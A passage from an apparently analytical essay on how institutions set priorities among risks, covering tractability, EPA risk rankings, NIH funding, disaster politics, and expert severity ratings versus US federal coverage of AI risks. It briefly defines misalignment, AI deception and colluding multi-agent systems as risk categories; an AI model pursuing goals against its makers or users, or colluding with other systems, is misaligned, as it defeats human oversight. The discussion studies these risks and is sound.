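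The formula helps separate good reasons for choosing an easy question from bad ones because it measures the share of a problem solved, not the number of papers published. A researcher who chooses the small problem because a year on it is worth 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the large one, is following Medawar's advice. Another may choose it because it offers four quick papers instead of one. If those papers solve only 0.5% of the small problem, her year is worth 0.005, half as much as a year on the large one, and she has mistaken ease of publication for tractability.

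Work on an easy question can also be valuable if it speeds up later work on a harder one. Suppose a year spent improving a method solves nothing by itself, but raises the rate for the large problem from 0.01% to 0.05% for the next ten researcher-years. That year adds 0.4 in total, 20 times the value of a year on the small problem. The gain depends on somebody then using the method on the large problem, so researchers who spend ten years improving a method and never apply it can't justify their work this way.

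### Guessing what will be solvable

In practice, few people calculate any of this. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* notes that exact numbers are usually unavailable for tractability or neglectedness. In the example, the better choice depends on whether a researcher-year removes 0.01% or 0.05% of the large problem, and nobody could reliably estimate that for an unsolved problem.

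Researchers' preference for tractable questions would matter less if most problems were about equally tractable. In a 2022 essay listed in the EA Forum's *Tractability* entry, Thomas Kwa argues that, under certain assumptions, problems don't differ dramatically in tractability. Researchers could then choose mainly by size and neglectedness. But that rule is risky when a problem may have no solution. For example, Drexler's molecular assemblers would be impossible to build if Smalley was right about the chemistry.

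Uncertainty can make the harder problem the better choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate for the large problem is 0.01% and a 10% chance that an untested method would raise it to 0.2%. The average is 0.029%, so a researcher-year there is worth 0.029, more than the 0.02 available from the small problem. The most likely result is still disappointing, so a funder with many projects has good reason to take the risk, but a student who needs a job in three years does not.

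Funders can also pay to test whether a method works before committing to a problem. For example, a team with ten researcher-years can expect a total of 0.29 if it puts them all into the large problem. It can expect about 0.34 if it spends the first year testing the method and the other nine on whichever problem then looks better. The test improves the expected result even though it will probably show that the method doesn't work.

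Past neglect can make a problem look less tractable than it is. Stoeger and colleagues note that researchers may lack the laboratory materials they need to explore little-studied genes. Suppliers have little reason to develop materials nobody is asking for, so researchers and suppliers may each wait for the other. Before rejecting a proposal because the field has made no progress, a reviewer should therefore check whether anyone has seriously tried.

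### What AI researchers study

In 2020 the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80% of them. He observed that these were the principles engineers could most easily express mathematically and turn into technical fixes. A programmer can compare a loan model's error rates for men and women, but she can't calculate whether the bank should use such a model at all. Fairness is also a serious matter, so its popularity in the guidelines doesn't prove that their writers chose it because it was easy.

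Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas made a broader criticism in *Solving for X?* (2021), arguing that AI governance had mostly dealt with clear, separate problems that someone had already defined. They accepted that such work may be necessary, but proposed a framework for finding new problems as well. The formula above is also limited to defined problems, since nobody can estimate the size of a problem that no one has described. But a search for new problems can turn up imaginary ones, and it takes time away from known ones.

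Newer counts show what researchers have actually worked on. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. By a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems, 2,182 were about AI safety. Three topics made up 72% of these:

- interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model (761 papers)
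- red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422)
- alignment training, which adjusts how a model behaves (398)

Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about deceptive models, keeping untrustworthy models under control, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. About 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, not counting catastrophic risk, compared with 78% of the AI ethics abstracts.

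Ease of measurement could explain why safety researchers paid little attention to discrimination and also published little on the catastrophes they often describe as their main concern. A researcher can attack a chatbot thousands of times and have software score the replies. Studying harm in a hospital requires patients and the hospital's permission, and studying biological weapons requires security precautions and perhaps a government partner. Silva instead attributes the pattern to the field's view of whose suffering counts as a catastrophe, and points out that no safety abstract named Black communities. That may explain the lack of attention to discrimination, but it doesn't explain the lack of research on catastrophes.

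The 1.3% figure probably understates work on catastrophic risks, though. Each paper was assigned only one main topic, so a study of model internals that could help detect deception may have been counted as interpretability. Silva also excluded workshops, preprints and company reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the latest safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts. Some results on weapons may also be too dangerous to publish.

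Automated measurement makes progress easy to report, whether or not a risk has fallen. Richard Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, rise as models become more generally capable. A company could therefore get a publishable improvement just by building a more powerful, and possibly more dangerous, model.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five American companies and six American universities, dated from January 2020 to March 2025 and including research from company websites. The researchers classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They then searched all the papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship,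 they found such words in 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones. None of the papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Those percentages are rough because the search counted any paper that mentioned a hospital or finance, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones were about safety or reliability. It also missed papers that described the same risks using different terms.

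Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises existential risk. But universities have different incentives from companies, and their share was only slightly higher. Access to data may explain why. Companies have records of how people use their models, but publishing evidence of harm could invite lawsuits and drive away customers. Academics would gain from publishing such evidence, but they rarely have the records. Both groups can test models before release, which gives them reason to concentrate on that work.

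Harms that develop slowly are especially hard to study without such records. For their paper *Brainrot*, Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from major AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on risks to thinking and mental health. None was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because they rely on AI. The researchers suggest that a violent image is easy to recognise, while dependence on a chatbot may appear only over many conversations. They say the causes they list for this neglect are largely their own perception. They also note that the media and other academics have discussed these risks a great deal, so the gap is mainly in technical research.

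Leaving a risk to another discipline is sensible if that discipline's results reach the people who build and regulate AI, but there are signs that they often don't. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations between authors stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. They also describe a common complaint that engineers can't easily turn ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion into changes to a model. A problem that is intractable for one profession can be fairly easy for another. An engineer may be right that she can do little with such a proposal, while a lawyer could turn it into a right of appeal against an automated decision.

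If researchers follow the available methods and data, their work should shift when new ones arrive. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of Silva's count in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and their number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release. This growth is consistent with the theory, since researchers suddenly had powerful chatbots to test. But the chatbots also brought new risks, so we can't tell from the growth whether researchers were attracted by the risks or by having something new to test.

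Companies could test these explanations by offering anonymised chat records to academics and choosing half of the applicants by lottery. If the winners then did much more research on dependence than the other applicants, a lack of data had been limiting their work. If both groups kept studying the same topics as before, the cause would more likely be what journals publish and funders pay for.

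## Comparing attention with the size of the harm

Before explaining why institutions neglect serious risks, we need to check whether they do. The most direct way is to rank a list of problems by the harm they do, rank them again by the attention they get, and compare the two rankings. A hypothetical city safety office with 100 staff shows how this works.

| Problem | Deaths a year | Rank by harm | Staff | Rank by attention |
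|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at home | 80 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Road crashes | 60 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| House fires | 10 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| Floods | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Playground accidents | 1 | 5 | 15 | 3 |

Statisticians often summarise such a comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For n problems it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a problem's two ranks. For the five problems in the table, the squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/120, or −0.1. This is close to zero, so the office seems to ignore the size of the harm.

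But if the researcher leaves out falls, perhaps because the health service deals with them, the correlation for the other four problems is 0.8. The conclusion can therefore depend on whether the researcher includes a single problem. Playground accidents are a peripheral issue either way, since they get about 15% of the staff and cause about 1% of the deaths.

### The EPA ranks its own problems

In 1986 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked roughly 75 of its managers and experts to compare the risks from different kinds of pollution. They published their rankings as *Unfinished Business* (1987). Morgenstern (1987), whose office ran the project, describes the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

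The staff divided pollution into 31 problems that roughly matched the agency's programmes. Four groups then spent about nine months ranking the problems, with one group each for cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and "welfare" losses such as corroded buildings and hazy views. They never combined the four rankings, because they had no agreed way to compare a case of cancer with a dead river. They rated only the risk that remained under existing controls.

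The participants had much less data than they had hoped for. For toxic chemicals in the air, they had reasonably good figures on about 30 substances out of hundreds or possibly thousands, and they had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or just the ones somebody had measured. Morgenstern calls the results expert opinion rather than objective analysis, though he says the participants ended up confident in them.

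No problem ranked near the top or near the bottom for all four kinds of harm. In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the experts' rankings with polls the Roper Organization conducted between 1984 and 1986. The table adds Morgenstern's account of how much effort the agency was making.

| Problem | Experts' view of the remaining risk | Public's rank, out of 15 | EPA effort |
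|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low | 1 | High |
| Chemical accidents | Mixed, or medium to low | 3 | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | 15 | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. Chemical accidents were an exception. The public ranked them third but the EPA did little about them, so public concern evidently wasn't enough by itself to get the agency's attention. Morgenstern counted them among the larger risks that the agency was neglecting, although Allen's summary rated them lower.

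Allen thought that people worried more about hazardous waste than the experts did because it was dramatic, was imposed on them, and could be blamed on a particular company. Indoor air pollution, by contrast, comes from ordinary things such as paint and cleaning products, whose benefits are obvious. People's worry about waste went beyond their own safety. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 36% knew of toxic waste problems in their own communities, and 16% thought any was close enough to threaten their health.

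The mismatch doesn't prove that the EPA's priorities were wrong. Morgenstern says some problems, such as factories and cities discharging waste into rivers, may have ranked low because the agency's own work had reduced the risk. He thinks this defence is weaker for hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even though the government had previously spent little on it.

In 1989 the agency's next head, William Reilly, asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists and other experts, to review the rankings. The 39 members of the board's committee agreed with the main conclusion. In the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), they wrote that there had been "little correlation" between the resources the agency gave to different problems and the risks those problems posed. This was their judgement, unlike the statistic for the city safety office.

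They were less impressed by the rankings themselves. The list of 31 compared pollutants with sources of pollution, such as mines, and with groups of people, such as workers. Most entries were too broad for anyone to rank with confidence. The health panel named only four problems as having the firmest evidence of high risk: outdoor air pollution, indoor air pollution, drinking water, and workers' exposure to chemicals.

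The ecology panel gave its highest rating to climate change, ozone depletion, habitat destruction and species extinction. The 1987 staff had ranked damage to rivers and wetlands but left out the wider loss of habitats and species, because they had built their list around existing laws and programmes. They found mismatches between the agency's programmes but could easily miss a problem that had no programme.

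### Research money and the burden of disease

Medical research allows a more precise comparison because governments count deaths and record what they spend on each disease. *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compares the NIH's spending on 29 conditions with six measures of the harm each did in the United States.

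The most comprehensive measure was the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, with the years of illness weighted by severity. Someone who lives for five years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies ten years early loses 11 DALYs, one from illness and ten from early death.

| Measure of burden | Correlation with NIH funding |
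|---|---|
| New cases, existing cases, or days in hospital | No significant relation |
| Deaths | 0.40 |
| Years of life lost | 0.42 |
| DALYs | 0.62 |

Whether NIH funding seems to follow the burden of disease depends on how that burden is measured. Someone who counted hospital days could conclude that the NIH ignored it, but disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) explained about 38% of the variation in funding, which is a lot for a single factor. Some conclusions held for each of the last three measures Gross and colleagues used. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia got generous funding for the harm they did, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition common among smokers), peptic ulcers, and conditions around birth got relatively little.

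A more recent comparison, by Carter and Gevorkian (2024), found a much weaker relationship between disease burden and NIH funding. Across 27 diseases, none of five measures of burden explained even 3% of the variation in funding. HIV/AIDS gets far more money than its present burden in the United States would predict, but even without it, each measure explained less than 10%. Carter and Gevorkian attribute a recent weakening of the relationship to new money for Alzheimer's disease, and they doubt that an objective analysis of burdens would justify that money.

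Both diseases also show why the current burden of a disease is a poor guide to the value of researching it. AIDS deaths in the United States fell steeply after 1995, largely because research had produced effective drugs, and each fall made continued research look more excessive. Alzheimer's raises the opposite problem. The number of old people is growing and a treatment may take 20 years to develop, so a funder has to consider how many people will have the disease by then.

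*Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting* (Johnson, 1998) reports that the NIH defends its spending as following scientific opportunity, while critics say it follows politics. Opportunity is a fair reason for spending not to match the burden of disease, as the tractability calculations in the previous section showed, but it is easy to claim after the money has been spent. The defence would be stronger if reviewers rated the prospects for research on each disease before Congress set the budget, and those ratings then predicted the spending.

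An institute's age also seems to affect its funding. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found a correlation of 0.636 between an NIH institute's age in 1998 and the logarithm of its budget. Established institutes have staff, grant-holders and allies in Congress who can protect their share. However, Congress may also have founded institutes for the most harmful diseases first. Cancer got one in 1937 and heart disease in 1948, and both are still major causes of death.

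### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

The EPA's experts thought that public concern influenced the agency's priorities, but they had no direct evidence of how. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines one possible route, elections, using data on natural disasters in the United States, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparation.

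Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If they are right, politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to spend on relief, even though preparedness is much more useful. In The Dish's *Prevention Isn't Good Politics* (2012), Malhotra said that American spending on disaster relief had increased thirteenfold since 1988. Larger disasters and more building on exposed coasts could explain some of that increase, so it doesn't by itself show that politicians were chasing votes.

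Impatience may not fully explain the voters' behaviour. Suppose a $1 million flood wall prevents $15 million of damage, spread evenly over 30 years. It would prevent $2 million in the first four-year presidential term, twice its cost, so even a voter who cared only about those four years should want it. But a household knows who sent its relief cheque, while a family whose house stayed dry may not know that the wall made any difference.

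Better information might change how people vote. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that found people opposed such spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions, rather than because they had never experienced a disaster. This result is more hopeful than Healy and Malhotra's because a government can tell residents what a flood wall has saved without waiting for the next flood.

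The $15 figure may overstate what further preparation would save. It is based on preparations governments had already made, and they may have chosen the best projects first. Another flood wall in a town that rarely floods would save less. Some of the money may also have gone to well-run places that would have had less damage anyway. Preparedness would still be a good investment even if the estimate were several times too high.

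### Disasters that have never happened

Unlike floods, a catastrophe without precedent has no records or survivors who remember it, and people trying to prevent one get no evidence that they are succeeding. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called the resulting neglect "the tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by using a little more.

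Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect rare, extreme risks. They can't recall an example. They also feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. And the threat of punishment deters nobody if the disaster would bankrupt the people responsible or destroy the courts that would try them.

The first reason is the availability heuristic, which psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something rare is easier to remember than something common. Later experiments found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed far more. If an event has never happened, people can only think of examples from films or novels.

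Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued in 1999 that availability can also spread through a population in a "cascade". A vivid report makes a danger easy to imagine. Some people then believe in it because others seem to, and doubters keep quiet so as not to look callous. Politicians respond, which produces more coverage. Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around an old chemical dump. Residents' campaigns in the late 1970s helped bring about the 1980 Superfund law on abandoned waste sites, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of serious harm to health was weak.

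Kuran and Sunstein's account of cascades would explain why the public put chemical waste first in the Roper polls. They accepted that a cascade can also draw attention to a real danger, so a cascade alone doesn't show whether the fear is justified. But it needs something vivid to start it, and when a risk has no victims or photographs, specialists have to draw attention to it with arguments.

In the mid-1980s, people ranked global warming last. Allen suggested that they did so because it lay far in the future, was outside ordinary experience, had too many causes to assign blame, and was unfamiliar. He expected concern to rise as people learned about it, and concern rose during the hot summer of 1988.

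People who prevent a disaster have trouble proving that they did. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits and might fail when 2000 began. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been exaggerated. Italy, which had prepared much less than the United States, also had few problems. Critics took this as evidence of waste, though Italian firms may have benefited from software others had repaired.

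Governments do sometimes act on unprecedented risks. In September 1987 they agreed in Montreal to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before anyone could identify a person who had been harmed. Thomas attributed the agreement to an international scientific consensus on the risks. The negotiators also had advantages that climate negotiators lacked. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which gave the public something to picture, and manufacturers had reason to think they could develop substitutes.

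### Whose ranking should count

The psychologist Paul Slovic rejected the assumption, made in this comparison so far, that the experts' ranking is correct and the public's is a source of error. In a study published in 1979, he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

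When the researchers asked laypeople to estimate deaths in an average year, they gave nuclear power a very low figure, so an overestimate of ordinary deaths does not explain the League members' ratings. The experts' ratings mostly followed annual deaths. Slovic's later work identified features that raise people's sense of risk, including dread, the possibility of a catastrophe, and a lack of consent from those exposed.

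An estimate of harm should include the possibility of a catastrophe, so experts who looked only at average years may have been the ones making the mistake. Consent and fairness, by contrast, concern who bears a harm rather than how large it is. Suppose a factory's smoke kills two neighbours a year and mountaineering kills ten climbers. Mountaineering ranks first by number of deaths, but the factory ranks first for anyone who gives a death from an imposed risk more than five times the weight of a death from a chosen one. Toxicologists cannot prove that weight wrong.

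The EPA's experts rated hazardous waste a low risk partly because relatively few people lived near the sites. But in 1987 the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice reported that race was the strongest predictor of where commercial hazardous waste facilities were located in the United States. A national total can't show that the same communities keep bearing the harm. The Science Advisory Board agreed that the public's view of risk includes values such as justice and equity, and that the EPA should not base its policy on scientific understanding alone.

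Slovic's argument doesn't justify all of the public's ranking, though. Global warming could be catastrophic, and it threatens huge numbers of people who never agreed to it, including many who did little to cause it. People who knew the facts and applied those values consistently would hardly have ranked it last of 15. Allen's simpler explanation, that few people had heard much about it, fits better.

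Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, defended expert ranking of risks in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a lawsuit over a waste site in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. The remaining dispute was over whether to spend $9.3 million to burn some of the soil. The site was a swamp where no children played. A child could already safely eat small amounts of dirt there on 70 days a year, and burning the soil would raise that to 245 days.

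Breyer blamed a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, regulators fill gaps in their knowledge with cautious assumptions, and each new scare leads to more such laws and assumptions. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, partly protected from politics, compare risks across agencies and move resources towards the larger ones. Sunstein took a similar position in his later work. He accepted that governments should respect people's values, but argued that many public fears are plain mistakes about probability, which officials have no duty to act on.

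Giving experts the decision is a problem because they also have values and interests. The Science Advisory Board pointed out that ranking risks requires assumptions about how serious a risk to an old person is compared with a risk to an infant, or how serious cancer is compared with infertility. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic reported in 1992 that toxicologists who worked for industry judged chemicals less dangerous than academic toxicologists did. Breyer's civil servants might settle such questions without telling anyone, and voters could not easily remove those officials.

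Giving people the facts and asking them again can help separate values from mistakes, as it can with the workers who never complain about a chemical. If residents stop worrying about a waste site when they see how little of the chemical reaches their water, they were probably worried about the chance of harm. If they still object because the company dumped it there without asking them, more data won't help, and an official who calls them irrational has misunderstood the complaint. Some will also distrust the agency's figures, as anyone living near Love Canal might.

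The EPA could then let experts estimate the size and distribution of each harm while elected officials decide how much extra weight to give harms that people did not choose. Publishing those weights would let critics check whether the government applied them equally to radon and waste dumps. This would not settle the disagreement between Slovic and Breyer, because someone would still have to decide which features of a harm deserve extra weight.

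### From a ranking to a budget

Even a ranking of harms that everyone accepted would not show where to spend the next dollar, because that also depends on how hard each harm is to reduce. Thomas observed that the last 5% of pollution is usually the hardest and most expensive to remove, and the New Hampshire swamp is an extreme example of this.

*Unfinished Business* did not examine how controllable each risk was. Morgenstern admits that leaving this out made the project more manageable and less threatening to participating managers, since nobody could read the results directly as a list of programmes to cut. Without that information, he says, the project's staff couldn't be certain that moving money towards the higher risks would do any good.

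Morgenstern suspected that work on large, neglected risks would achieve more per dollar than work on established programmes, for two reasons. He expected the first actions on any problem to achieve more per dollar than later ones, so programmes with long histories probably had less left to gain. He also thought that first steps on a large, neglected risk, such as research and public education, would be very good value even if the agency could never regulate it. Indoor radon is a plausible case, because homeowners can test for it cheaply without a government inspection. But Morgenstern had no analysis to support his view, and a problem can also be neglected because nothing works against it.

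The Science Advisory Board's first recommendation was that the EPA look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, which may not be found in the largest risks. A critic who compared spending only with total deaths could therefore accuse an agency that followed this advice of setting the wrong priorities.

Estimates of harm from rare disasters are very uncertain. If a type of accident hasn't happened in 50 years, its annual probability could be almost zero or as high as about 6%, since even at 6% there would be roughly a 5% chance of going 50 years without one. If such an accident would cost $1 trillion, the expected annual loss is $1 billion at a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, but $10 million at 1 in 100,000. That difference could move the accident from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and records of past losses couldn't be used to tell which figure was right. The experts who ranked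 AI risks in the Delphi study had to make this kind of judgement about harms nobody has yet seen.

Uncertainty doesn't justify leaving such a risk at the bottom of the list. The Science Advisory Board argued that when damage could be widespread and recovery very slow, early action is like an insurance premium, because waiting could be worse than acting unnecessarily. It thought the case was strongest for actions with other benefits, such as saving energy, which would also reduce air pollution and oil imports. This reasoning still needs a minimum probability, because otherwise it could justify spending the whole budget on any imagined disaster that was large enough.

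An agency may also lack the legal power to follow its own ranking. The EPA ranked exposure to chemicals at work as a high health risk but put little effort into it, though workplace safety was mainly the job of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. A fair comparison would include the effort of every body responsible for a problem. The EPA had no clear authority over indoor air pollution, so the gap between risk and effort there was real, but Congress was at least partly responsible for it.

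Where the EPA had authority, it had little freedom. Morgenstern writes that it administered nine major laws with more goals than it could afford to meet, and that Congress didn't accept "we were working on something more important" as an excuse for missing one. According to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency could move at most $1 million between parts of the same budget account without formal approval. Its operating budget that year was $1.7 billion in 1982 dollars.

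Terry Davies, then at the Conservation Foundation, an environmental research group, described how mistrust made this worse. Congress thought the EPA was stalling, so it wrote more detailed laws. The details were often impractical, so the agency carried them out badly, and Congress trusted it even less. Better rankings would not have broken this cycle unless Congress believed them.

The exercises changed some of what the EPA did. According to GAO, all ten EPA regional offices completed their own comparative risk studies, and headquarters told them to request money for high-risk areas in their 1994 budgets. GAO had also asked Congress to consider relative risk when funding the agency, but GAO later closed that request as "not implemented", although many members had introduced bills with the same aim. Louisiana State University's law school says *Unfinished Business* became "a cudgel" in the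 fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections, which the report had not proposed.

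## Which risks AI governance documents cover

Two studies from 2026 together make a comparison like the EPA's possible for AI. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much harm 24 AI risks could do, and Hung and colleagues counted how many US federal documents on AI mention each of those risks. Four researchers worked on both studies, and both used a list that an earlier project had condensed from 74 frameworks and 1,725 separate risks.

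### How the experts rated severity

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Some answered an invitation and others put themselves forward. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them completed the survey. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to volunteer, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Of those who gave an employer, 12 worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies.

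The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might do by September 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose an expert gives 10 points to negligible, 15 to minor, 25 to substantial, 28 to severe and 22 to catastrophic. Her severity score is 0.10×1 + 0.15×2 + 0.25×3 + 0.28×4 + 0.22×5, or 3.37. The researchers then averaged the scores for each risk.

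Risks with the same average score can differ greatly in expected harm, because each level covers losses many times larger than the level below. Suppose one risk will certainly do $10 million of damage, which counts as substantial, and another has an even chance of doing almost none or $100 billion. Both score 3, but the expected loss is $10 million for the first and about $50 billion for the second. The experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are therefore a better guide to expected harm than their average scores.

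Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The threshold of $100 billion in losses is lower than the word "catastrophe" may suggest, since Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005. One disaster could also belong to several categories. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The 18 chances therefore can't be combined as if they were independent, which would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely even if each chance were only 10%.

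The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that standard a forecast of 2% would be consistent with one of 20%. The experts' ranking would still be useful if they exaggerated every risk by the same factor, but it would be misleading if they exaggerated most the risks that had no past cases. They also disagreed more about such risks, which include misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of the people who made or use it.

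### How a language model read the documents

Hung and colleagues took their documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They selected US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or a vote, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. AI is a small part of some of these documents, such as a section of a flood-forecasting act that lists AI as a possible research topic for National Weather Service fellows. That section has no reason to discuss the concentration of power, so a risk's absence from many of the documents doesn't necessarily mean it was neglected.

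Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by the company Anthropic, classified the documents. It scored each one on each risk:

- 1 if the document didn't mention the risk
- 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, without specific measures
- 3 if it set out explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more

Scoring 684 documents on 24 risks produced 16,416 scores. For each risk, *breadth* is the share of all documents that scored 2 or 3, and *depth* is the share of those documents that scored 3. For dangerous capabilities, 83 documents scored 2 and 40 scored 3, so breadth was 18.0% (123 of 684) and depth was 32.5% (40 of 123).

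The model was supposed to count a document as covering a risk only if the document addressed the risk itself. For instance, a law that creates an oversight board doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

The researchers chose the model after a small trial that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the wider project, warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses the language of governance. One version of its *AI Governance Map* rejected the high count for governance failure because the model had not interpreted the term accurately enough. The federal study ranks governance failure second, with 267 documents. The scoring rule should have prevented the mistake, but Hung and colleagues still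 call for more extensive validation.

The very low counts are easier to trust. The model found the centralisation of power in only 21 documents. If it had wrongly reported this risk in 3% of the documents that never mention it, those errors would account for about 20 of the 21. If it had instead missed half of the documents that do mention it, the true figure would be 42, still only 6% of the collection. Either way, few federal documents on AI discuss the risk.

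### Severe risks and the documents that mention them

Neither team compared severity with coverage directly, so the table below combines their figures for the five risks that the experts scored highest. The chances of catastrophe assume no new safeguards.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents mentioning it | Documents treating it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
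| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 (18.0%) | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 (36.7%) | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 (16.4%) | 48 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 (3.1%) | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 (13.3%) | 25 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception or hacking, whether someone misuses the systems or they go wrong on their own. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

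The severity scores differ by only 0.05, so they can't explain why the most mentioned of the five risks appears in 12 times as many documents as the least mentioned. The chance of a catastrophe doesn't explain it either, since the experts thought power centralisation was slightly more likely than competitive dynamics to cause one.

More documents (332, or 48.5%) mention the security of AI systems than any other risk. This category covers flaws that let an attacker break into a system or manipulate it. It isn't among the five most severe risks, though its severity score could be only slightly lower. Better security may reduce other risks, because an attacker who takes over a capable system can use it for fraud or to attack other computers. Security's absence from the top five therefore doesn't show that it is a minor issue.

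These figures only partly support critics who think that officials worry about bias and ignore catastrophic dangers. More documents mention dangerous capabilities (123) than unfair discrimination (87), but the numbers that cover each in detail are almost equal (40 and 37). The comparison also depends on how the list divides up the risks. It has a separate category for systems that work less well for some groups than for others, which 84 documents mention. Depending on how many documents mention both kinds of bias, between 87 and 171 mention at least one. Similarly, between 123 and 235 mention dangerous capabilities, weapons or both. These ranges overlap, so the published totals don't show which subject gets more coverage.

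The critics' argument is stronger for misalignment. The experts estimate that, without new safeguards, misalignment has about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is higher than their estimate for false information. But only 38 documents (5.6%) mention misalignment, and ten cover it in detail. Nine documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems collude, come into conflict or trigger one another's failures.

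Two of the counts in the table are doubtful. The figure for competitive dynamics may be too high because many federal documents urge the United States to stay ahead of China. A model that overestimates coverage might count such a document as covering the risk, although a human reader would see that it encourages the race without discussing its dangers. Only 41 of the 251 documents set out measures in any detail.

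The figure for weapons and cyberattacks may be too low, because Hung and colleagues' appendix has the definitions of weapons and fraud under each other's headings. If the model's labels followed the headings, 112 documents mention weapons and 160 mention fraud. If they followed the definitions, 160 documents (23.4%) mention weapons and 112 mention fraud, which would make the gap between weapons and discrimination much wider.

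The totals include proposals, so all 40 detailed treatments of dangerous capabilities could in principle come from bills that never passed. In that case, the risk would have received plenty of attention without any law being passed to address it. Readers can filter the wider collection by legislative status in an online chart from the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

### Familiar law and missing risks

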